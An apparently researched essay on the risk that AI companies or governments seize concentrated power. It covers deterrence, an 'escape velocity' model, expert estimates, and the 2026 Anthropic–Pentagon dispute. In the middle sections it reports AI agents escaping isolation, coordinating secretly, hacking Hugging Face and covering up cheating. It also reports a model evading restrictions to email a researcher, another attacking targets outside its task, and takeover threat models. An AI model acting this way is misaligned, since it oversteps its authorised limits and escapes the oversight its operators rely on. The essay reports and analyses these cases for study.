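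The president may also see the company as an ally. nonplus thinks a very small group is most likely to gain control of the future in one of two ways: an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or the elected head of a democracy teams up with a leading AI company. In the second case, the police are no obstacle because the person who commands them is working with the company.

Readers of these essays disagree about whether a company or a government would end up in charge. Linch, commenting on Cotra's essay, says that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than rule by a company. Nationalisation worries Linch too, because the executive branch could then decide in detail what the most advanced AI is trained to do. A reader of *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* thinks that if the transition to superintelligence is fast, the developer is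 more likely to gain power than the government that nominally controls its territory, if humans gain it at all.

The home government seems to be the biggest obstacle for a company acting alone, since it is the only opponent that can physically enter the company's premises. But stopping a company by taking it over gives the same AI to whoever runs the government. In a podcast interview with Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar of Forethought favours giving several branches of government access to the best AI systems. A legislature or court with its own access would have some chance of checking both the company and the president.

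### Other countries' nuclear weapons

Even if a company got past its own government, or worked with it, other major powers could still threaten nuclear retaliation. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, say that a decisive strategic advantage would require reducing the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level, and that many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. In support, they cite Mitre and colleagues, Winter-Levy and Lalwani, and a forthcoming paper by Coates, who concludes that even the only country with powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage.

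The conditions are demanding because an attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, silos and bombers, and then stop whatever survived. Suppose that 100 warheads survive and that the attacker's defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the others. The chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To have a 95% chance of losing no city, the attacker would need about a 99.95% chance of stopping each warhead, and would need to be sure of that figure without having tested the system against a real attack.

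Believers in the dominance doctrine, the view that the first to build superintelligence will overpower everyone else, reply that AI would change the numbers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's suggestion that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, with much better sensors to guide them. Cyberattacks might also prevent some missiles from being launched.

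Interceptors in space are the most concrete way a country might break nuclear deterrence. In a November 2026 Forethought podcast, Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss whether American dominance in space could do this, given that SpaceX could provide the United States with around 99% of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking the interceptors, blinding them with lasers from the ground, or striking the launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but choose not to use it.

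Thousands of interceptors take a long time to build and launch, and other countries would be watching. Patell and Guest warn that those countries might attack before the system was ready, even at the risk of nuclear war, if they believed their survival was at stake. That belief could lead them to attack even if a decisive advantage was technically impossible. Researchers differ widely on how likely such a preventive war is. Because of this risk, appearing close to a decisive advantage could be nearly as dangerous for an AI company as gaining one.

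Nuclear deterrence makes it hard for a company to rule the world, but it gives much less protection against a company that wants to take over its own country. No government would fire a nuclear missile at a data centre in Virginia, and a company that gained control of the American government would also control its nuclear weapons, which might help it to keep the country.

### A company that cannot control its own AI

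The discussion so far assumes that the company controls its AI. The dominance doctrine makes the same assumption, while people who hold what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls the extinction doctrine expect humans to lose control of superintelligence altogether. Today's systems are much less capable, but several got out of control in 2026.

Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), campaigners who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began escaping control inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet. They say that larger waves of activity followed in June, and that the agents started hacking other companies in July. They also describe a similar incident at Anthropic in which agents manipulated people.

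The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place on July 11–13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find until July 20 that its own agents, whose hacking skills it had been testing, had probably carried it out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test would score them.

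Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, says that this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The agents took over the computer cluster running their test. He says the main differences were that they didn't treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Breakthrough Journal says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that they broke their instructions, hacked outside databases and covered up their cheating.

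The disagreement about the agents' volition matters little for the question of company power, because OpenAI had not ordered the attack and took a week to learn whose agents had carried it out. A chief executive who relied on agents like these to seize a government could find them pursuing a different goal partway through, or exposing him by accident.

A company can also lose its lead if it can't reliably control its models. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Each time a leading company holds back a model for safety, its rivals have time to catch up, but a company that keeps its lead by being reckless is less likely to be in control at the end.

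This obstacle isn't reassuring, because a company's failure to control its AI protects the public from the company but not from the AI. Christiano thinks an out-of-control swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. Developers are also working hard to make their systems obey, and each improvement reduces the protection that disobedience gives against an ambitious chief executive.

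### Escape velocity

These obstacles all take time to have an effect, and a fast enough company might get past them first. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* presents a simple model of this. It responds to a public exchange between the investor Gavin Baker and Anthropic's Sholto Douglas and Dario Amodei about whether a single company could dominate everything.

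In the model, a company "escapes" if it reaches a self-sustaining level of power before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger, coordinate and use their own power against it. If T is the time the company needs, and R, C and D are the times the others need for recognition, coordination and deployment, the company escapes when

T < R + C + D.

Whether opponents could stop a company depends heavily on how fast its power grows, as a rough example shows. Suppose a company starts with 1% of the power its opponents could combine, and its power relative to theirs doubles at a steady rate. It would match them after log₂(100), or about 6.6, doublings. That would take about 40 months if each doubling took six months, but less than seven months if each took one. Opponents who needed 18 months to organise would win easily in the first case, but would be almost a year too late in the second.

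The essay's historical examples are Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and Imperial Japan. All three expanded faster than their enemies could unite, then slowed down and lost to a coalition. The alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union shows that even bitter ideological opponents can cooperate against a serious enough threat. According to the essay, Anthropic's rapid growth has provoked an early version of the same reaction: Meta's price war, a coalition of large AI companies that support open-weight models, and the American government's disputes with Anthropic.

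According to one of the comments, the historical comparison may not hold for AI. Large organisations have always become harder to coordinate as they grew, which gave smaller opponents a chance. But copies of one AI system could probably coordinate much better than people can, or than AI systems from rival companies can. An organisation of such copies might keep growing past the size at which an empire would start to break up.

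The comparison also overstates the company's position. Napoleon already had a state and an army, and his enemies had to form an alliance across a continent. An AI company starts out inside a state that can act against it alone. For that state, C is close to zero, and D may be only the time it takes to get a court order or send the police. That leaves R, the time officials take to recognise the danger, so keeping its progress secret helps the company a great deal.

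One proposal is to watch growth in companies' annual revenue and countries' shares of AI computing power to see whether anyone is nearing escape velocity. Revenue is a poor measure of the power to resist a government, however, because a company can earn a great deal and still be unable to stop an arrest. More useful measures would be how much of its best AI a company keeps to itself and how much of the state could still function if the company switched its systems off.

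### What the probability estimates can bear

nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, if superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. About 8 of those percentage points come from routes that involve only the head of an AI company, and more than half of the total comes from routes that involve a head of government. The figures combine nonplus's gut estimates with a simple model based on more detailed gut estimates, and their uncertainty ranges are wide.

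*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey, which questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. After each round the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. Power centralisation scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, just below the highest score of 3.49. When the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralisation. Only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often, at 26.8%.

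| Event | Assumption | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 people control the future | Superintelligence this century, and AI that does what its controllers intend | about 23% | nonplus |
| The same, through a company head alone | The same | about 8% | nonplus |
| A company head becomes dictator | AI itself doesn't take over | 2% to 20% | Kastner |
| Catastrophic harm from power centralisation by 2030 | No new measures against AI risks | 18% | Saeri and colleagues |
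| The same | Practical, cost-effective measures | 11% | Saeri and colleagues |
| AI takeover | Developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can | about 50% | Christiano |

The survey's 18% covers more than takeovers. Saeri and colleagues define power centralisation so broadly that it includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits. They count harm as catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. An expert who expects a few AI companies to get very rich and cost everyone else more than $100 billion could therefore give a high number without expecting anybody to seize a government. The 95% confidence interval, 12.1% to 24.8%, describes the uncertainty in the panel's average opinion, not how often the panel is right.

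The estimates by nonplus and by Kastner's colleagues at the AI Futures Project are at least about seizing power, and nonplus's 8% for a company head alone falls between the colleagues' 2% and 20%. That is weak confirmation, because the estimates cover different events and people in this small field read one another's work. Both also leave out futures in which AI escapes human control. Someone who thinks nonplus's two conditions have an even chance of holding would halve nonplus's figures, to about 12% for a tiny group and 4% for a company head alone, and then add something for futures in which the conditions fail but a few people take control anyway.

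Breakthrough Journal is right to distrust seemingly precise numbers about catastrophes, and there is no record of past superintelligences to check these against. The relative sizes of one person's estimates are more useful than their absolute values. If nonplus overestimates every risk by a factor of three, routes through a company head alone still account for only about a third of the total risk. That share would change if governments were much worse at noticing and stopping a powerful company than nonplus assumes.

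## What happened when AI companies and governments clashed in 2026

nonplus expects a company's own government to notice its growing power and stop it. Nobody has tested this against a company trying to seize power, but in February 2026 the American government did try to make a leading AI company obey. Anthropic had refused to let the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its model Claude for two purposes.

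### The Defense Department's ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the US defence department told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to drop all its restrictions on Claude's use and accept a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

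Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so limiting surveillance to lawful uses would not rule out much. Amodei offered several times to help the department switch to another supplier.

Anthropic could not see how the department used the government version of Claude and had no technical means of blocking uses that the two restrictions prohibited. The department still wanted both removed, because it did not want any supplier to have a veto.

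On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency, and declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government shut a company out of defence contracts. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

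The Act, which dates from 1950, lets the president require a company to accept contracts necessary for national defence and to fulfil them before its other orders. The company keeps its property and gets paid, but wilful refusal is a crime. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* quotes *Fortune*'s AI editor, who thought using the Act on Anthropic would have been "a sort of soft nationalization".

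It is unclear whether the Act would have worked. The Commerce Department's rules ordinarily let a company reject such an order if the buyer won't meet the company's established terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply what was ordered. Anthropic could have argued that the two bans were established terms, and that a Claude retrained to ignore them was a product it had never supplied. No court considered the question, because Hegseth carried out his other threat.

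Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply chain risk and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. No American firm had received that label before (Newman, 2026, *The table Carney wants a seat at*).

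The ban on contractors threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of its own defence contract, worth up to $200 million. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company gave evidence that it could lose hundreds of millions or billions of dollars in cancelled contracts.

But the department could not stop using Claude immediately, and it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months. Segal notes that the American military was using Claude to support its operations in Iran when the department declared the company a risk. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban, and the department wrote in one message that the two sides were "very close".

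### Two laws and two rulings

On March 9, Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, usually called Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), covers the same kinds of interference by "any person".

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic had a back door into Claude, and it conceded that the model was no riskier than any other whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. Lin was also struck that Hegseth, days before calling Anthropic a threat, had proposed using a law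 that would have treated it as essential to national security.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was much more deferential. On April 8 it refused to suspend the FASCSA order while the case went on, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the department obtained AI during a war. On September 25 it upheld the order by two votes to one.

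Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour. The department feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. It pointed to an agency where Claude had turned down questions from researchers, and to a possible operation that Anthropic had called a breach of its terms of use. The majority found this sufficient, even if Anthropic meant no harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought FASCSA required a malicious motive, as Section 3252 does.

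The evidence about refusals was rather weak. In the incident that Lin's order describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem when it heard of it. The majority's other reason matters more for company power. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the judges held that Anthropic could influence the model because it had trained it and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its own models, so a government could use the same reasoning against any of them. The judges' concern is a much milder version of Forethought's worry about secret loyalties, since nobody showed that Anthropic had hidden anything in Claude.

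Supporters of the department think the case is about who commands the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Amodei himself had said that military decisions belong to the department. The two sides disagree over whether selling a tool while forbidding two uses of it amounts to making such decisions.

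Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under presidents of both parties, supported Anthropic in an October 20 brief. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that Hegseth reached his conclusion first and justified it later. They warned that no company could promise to build its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might get it blacklisted.

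The two rulings leave Anthropic with part of what it wanted. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, a permanent injunction still blocks the broader Section 3252 designation, but the department can order contractors to remove Claude from their work for it. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

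On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

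### Anthropic decides who may use Mythos

In April 2026, with both lawsuits under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. *What Happens If America Nationalizes AI?*, an article by Wong and Shroff in *The Atlantic* that month, compared its hacking ability to that of elite groups working for states. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks and could discover and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model got around its restrictions, reached the internet and emailed a researcher.

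Anthropic at first let only its own staff and a few customers use Mythos. It then gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, a group of companies that run important software and networks, so they could use Mythos for defence. The members included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic reasoned that securing the world's software might take years, while AI would become considerably better at attacking it within months.

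It is hard to think of a more responsible way to handle such a model if the company is going to build it at all. Releasing it to everyone would have helped attackers too, and keeping it private would have left the vulnerabilities in place until someone else's model found them. But Anthropic decided which infrastructure was important enough to protect first, and no law governed the choice. Two of the companies it chose, Google and Amazon, are investors in it. Nothing suggests that it chose them for that reason, but a public agency making the same choice would normally have to publish its criteria and answer complaints.

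Wong and Shroff reported that Mythos had revived talk in the American administration of using the Defense Production Act, and that several senators had proposed having federal agencies study nationalising AI. Wong and Shroff considered a full takeover unlikely, partly because the government would have to compensate the owners.

Officials also wanted to use Mythos. When Lin ruled in August, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on the model in what she called "an array of sensitive contexts", while its lawyers were telling her that Anthropic could not be trusted.

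Other governments had less influence. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* summarises an article by Emanuele Rossi, who observes that America's allies depend on technology that private companies own and Washington can restrict on its own authority. The cyber security chiefs of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of five English-speaking countries, warned that new models could make existing cyber risk assessments obsolete within months. An allied government whose banks were outside Glasswing could ask Anthropic or the White House for help but could not compel either to provide it.

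The heads of AI companies have begun to receive some of the treatment that states give one another. Rossi notes that at the G7 summit in France in June, Sam Altman of OpenAI held bilateral meetings with heads of government, with the agenda and protocol usual for visits between states.

### OpenAI restricts a function instead of a model

OpenAI faced a similar decision five months later. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. Two days later it began releasing the model anyway, first to selected organisations and then to paying users generally. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber functions.

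Anthropic had withheld an entire model, while OpenAI used filters to block one of its model's capabilities. OpenAI's approach lets far more people benefit, but a user who gets past the filters can use the blocked capability, as can anyone who steals the model's parameters and runs them without the filters.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with the filters switched off. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. So the trusted testers, who get the most capable version, may also have the most trouble keeping it to its assigned task. The institute tests models by agreement with their developers and could not have blocked the release.

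If Astra's hacking ability is comparable to that of Mythos, Anthropic's head start lasted about five months at most, which gives some idea of how long a company can be the only one with such a capability.

### Binding law and voluntary promises

Apart from its treatment of Anthropic, the American government mostly left decisions about frontier AI to the companies in 2026. On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

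*What AI nationalization could really look like* describes an earlier executive order that gives federal officials 30 days to review an advanced model before its public release. Senator Bernie Sanders criticised the order for making the review voluntary.

An official confirmed the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry to Reuters, which reported it in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026). The commission enforces American consumer and competition law. It can demand documents and sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, so it does not need the companies' consent to investigate.

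The European Union has the strongest general powers. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on developers of general-purpose models and stricter duties on developers of the most capable models. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have applied to the dispute over Claude even if the dispute had been with a European defence ministry.

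| Measure | Date | Legal force | What it provides for |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | September 29, 2026 | Voluntary | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company |
| US review before release | 2026 | Voluntary | 30 days for federal officials to examine an advanced model |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Confirmed September 30, 2026 | Binding powers, but no findings yet | Demands for documents and possible lawsuits |
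| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable from August 2, 2026 | Binding | Requests for information, tests, orders to withdraw a model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Binding | Duties on frontier developers, including registration from November 2026 |

Trump also named Jay Clayton to lead the government's work on the subject as head of a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (October 2026). A body like this can use powers that Congress has already given the president, but it can't place new legal duties on companies by itself.

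The government found legal grounds to shut a company out of defence work over two contract clauses, yet it relies on promises for the safety of that company's next model. It can use its power as a customer more easily than its power as a lawmaker, because a cabinet secretary can cancel a contract quickly, while new legislation needs a majority in Congress.

### Who yielded to whom

Neither side got what it wanted in the main dispute. The department never got Claude without restrictions, and Anthropic, which had wanted to remain a supplier on its own terms, ended up outside the department's supply chain, at least until the full appeals court rules otherwise.

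The dispute still shows that the government had a good deal of power. A social media post and an order from the Defense Secretary put a large part of Anthropic's business at risk within hours. Anthropic responded with a public statement, two lawsuits and an offer to help with the handover, which is how companies normally deal with governments. The department had skipped steps that the law required, but two appeals judges called the omission harmless and let the exclusion stand.

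National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the government may now be able to use such designations against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. Other AI companies that want to refuse a military use have to consider that risk.

Trump wrote that the country did not need Anthropic's technology. Those who think the government has become dependent note that the department kept using it for months, during a war, and that officials were soon asking about Mythos. Segal concludes that the balance between AI companies and the state is unsettled, and that nobody has answered the question of which should govern AI.

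Much of this dependence seems to have been the ordinary difficulty of replacing a supplier. The department gave itself until September 30, about seven months after Trump's order, to end all work that involved Anthropic, and Hegseth had other companies to turn to. Cotra's argument is about a government with no second supplier worth relying on, and the United States was not in that position for general military work in 2026.

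Mythos brought Anthropic closer to state-level power. For a few months Anthropic may have been the only company with a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and the government, which had just blacklisted the company, was interested almost at once. But the government wanted just one useful tool and had capable hackers of its own, so it was under no pressure to lift the blacklisting in return, and it did not. If Anthropic's advantage had also covered weapons, intelligence and research, and had lasted for years, Hegseth would have had much less to threaten the company with.

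The evidence for dependence is much stronger for America's allies, which use the same models but have far less power over the companies that build them.

### When the government and the company want the same thing

Many people respond to the power of AI companies by asking governments to take more control. In an interview that *The Economist* published on December 3, Bill Gates said that history would be "stunned" by how much authority Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk have. Hindustan Times' *'History will be stunned'* quotes him as saying that individual companies can no longer moderate the technology themselves. Business Today's *Bill Gates warns Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Dario Amodei have too much power* reports that he also wants the government to reassert its authority over them. Gates has experienced government intervention himself, because American regulators once tried to break up Microsoft,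 which he co-founded.

Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman's remark, made during the Anthropic dispute, that it might be better if building human-level AI were a government project, though he thought this unlikely. Alex Karp, the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, warned that companies which took people's jobs and also snubbed the military were inviting nationalisation. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argues for nationalising the two companies if investors lose faith in them.

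Partial public ownership is more likely than any of this. In July, Trump was planning to meet the heads of AI companies to discuss government stakes, according to a BBC report quoted in *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (Masnick, 2026). OpenAI had reportedly discussed handing over 5% of its shares.

These proposals would help against a company acting alone, but would do little about an elected leader and an AI company working together, a danger that nonplus rates higher. The two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and weapons that need no soldiers, would be especially valuable to such a leader.

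The public learned about the department's demand because the two sides fell out over it. If Anthropic had agreed, two lines would have disappeared from a contract and few outsiders would have known. Hegseth said that his other suppliers had never raised such concerns. They may have trusted the department or the law, or just wanted the business. Whatever their reasons, the department could get what one company refused from another that was willing to provide it.

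Thayer's side can fairly reply that elected officials should decide what the military does and that "all lawful uses" already excludes illegal ones. Anthropic's restrictions were also a poor safeguard, since the company could not check whether anyone was following them. But the reply holds only if the law is clear and somebody outside the executive enforces it, and Anthropic's complaint about surveillance was that the law had not caught up. Hadshar's proposal to give courts and legislatures their own access to the best AI would address this better than leaving the decision to a supplier.

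Public ownership could make the problem worse. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation has already begun through shares, subsidies and military purchases. He sees benefits in small public stakes, such as giving citizens a share of the profits, but warns about governments that are shareholder, customer and regulator at once. A government that owns part of a company loses money when it fines the company or helps a competitor, and as a customer it may want functions that it ought to forbid as a regulator.

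Kalash would put the shares in a separate public fund with limited voting rights and strong barriers against political control. Those barriers would be rules that officials must follow even when in a hurry. In the Anthropic case, Congress had required the department to give the company notice and a chance to respond, but Hegseth declared the company a risk without doing either.

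## What AI developers say they would do with such power

The dispute over Claude was about who may set limits on a powerful AI system. It left open what either side would do with far more power. Nobody can directly observe a person's aims, meaning the outcomes he would bring about if he could. But the heads of AI companies have written a good deal about what they want, some of it in private emails that a lawsuit made public years later.

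A statement about what AI is for can contain four quite different things:

- benefits, such as cures or wealth
- a distribution rule, which settles who shares in the benefits
- a decision procedure, which settles who makes the choices that affect everyone
- an end state, meaning what the world should be like afterwards

A developer who promises to cure cancer names a benefit without saying whether poor countries will get the drug, who will choose the next disease to work on, or what sort of society the patients will live in.

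### The emails among OpenAI's founders

OpenAI was founded partly to develop AI before Google did. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the message. Google owned DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Demis Hassabis runs. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's complaint in 2016 about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Musk was a rival, so his description is poor evidence of what Hassabis wanted.

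In a November 2015 email, Altman initially proposed bylaws that would require OpenAI's board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. OpenAI (2024) published this email and many others in December 2024, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, and the company chose which ones to include.

In July 2017, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever estimated that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Another co-founder, Greg Brockman, outlined a path in which OpenAI would be a non-profit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company from 2018, and after that a "Government project (when: ??)".

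Musk, then co-chair and by far the largest donor, wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. He proposed a board that would grow to 12 people, or 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". Each director would need a deep understanding of technology and "strong & sensible morals". Musk would appoint four directors, and Sutskever, Brockman and Altman would hold three more seats. On a board of 16, the founders would have seven votes and need two more for a majority. If everyone else opposed them, Musk wrote, they should probably lose. The board would have had no representative of the public, but the proposal is more exact about who would decide than any later text by an AI developer.

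A week later, on September 20, Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They reminded him that he feared an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and said it was a bad idea to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose to. Musk had told them he did not want to control the final AGI, but they thought the negotiation had shown otherwise.

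They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They admitted that they had let the hope of a financial return within two or three years drive their own decisions. They said they had thought so little about control because the subject had seemed "so hubristic" that they had "not been seriously considering the implications of success".

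Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reports that after this struggle Altman became chief executive, a job Musk had also wanted.

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that Musk wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. This is one party's version in a bitter lawsuit, and the company quotes no document for the remark about his children. OpenAI also says Musk told them he needed full control because he had been burned by not having it before. Plenty of founders of ordinary companies feel the same way.

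So in 2017 the founders could name what they wanted to avoid, a dictatorship. What they wanted instead was "to make the future good".

### OpenAI's public promises since 2018

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and to avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power". It said its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

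The promise fits what Brockman had written to Musk in January 2018, that OpenAI must not be willing to destroy the world in a last-minute race. But OpenAI judges whether a rival's values are good enough, and the Charter has no comparable instruction for what to do if OpenAI builds AGI first.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever suggested that major governments might set up a joint project for the leading developers to join, or that developers might agree to limit how much AI improved each year. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most capable systems and restrict their use. They also wrote that people around the world should decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" for AI, but said they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

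In April 2026, after somebody reportedly threw an incendiary device at his house, Altman published a blog post about the hostility around AI. PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* quotes his view that the prospect of AGI "makes people do crazy things", which he thought explained much of the drama between AI companies. The ring in *The Lord of the Rings* lets its owner dominate others and corrupts most people who touch it. In Altman's comparison, the ring was the "totalizing philosophy" of being the one to control AGI, rather than AGI itself. He proposed sharing the technology and keeping democratic institutions in charge, with OpenAI as a stakeholder that did not have all the power. The article questions why an unelected executive should be a stakeholder if the goal is to democratise AI.

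Later that month, Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that either a few companies could control superintelligence or people could hold power in a decentralised way, which he thought much better. He said key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes instead of being left to AI laboratories. In June, in *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, extended the warning to power concentrated in governments or individuals. They listed three goals for OpenAI: to build an automated AI researcher, accelerate the economy and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". They also wanted an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary. In August, Altman was still publicly worried about AI being in too few hands, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

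Giving everyone a personal AGI would not necessarily distribute power equally. A company with ten million copies of an AGI can run a research programme or an army, which a shopkeeper with one copy can't. The shopkeeper's copy would also presumably run on OpenAI's computers, where OpenAI could change it or switch it off. A rule for sharing power would have to cover computing power and control of training as well as access to AGI.

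### Amodei's essays

Dario Amodei has been far more specific about benefits. In October 2024, his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* described what the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives might bring if everything went right. He hoped that poor countries would by then be healthier than rich ones are today. His "dream scenario" for their economies was growth of 20% a year. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa's income per head would rise from about $2,000 to roughly $12,400 in ten years (2,000 × 1.2¹⁰) if the population stayed the same. Amodei calls that China's current level. An economist could check these predictions, though they may turn out to be wildly wrong.

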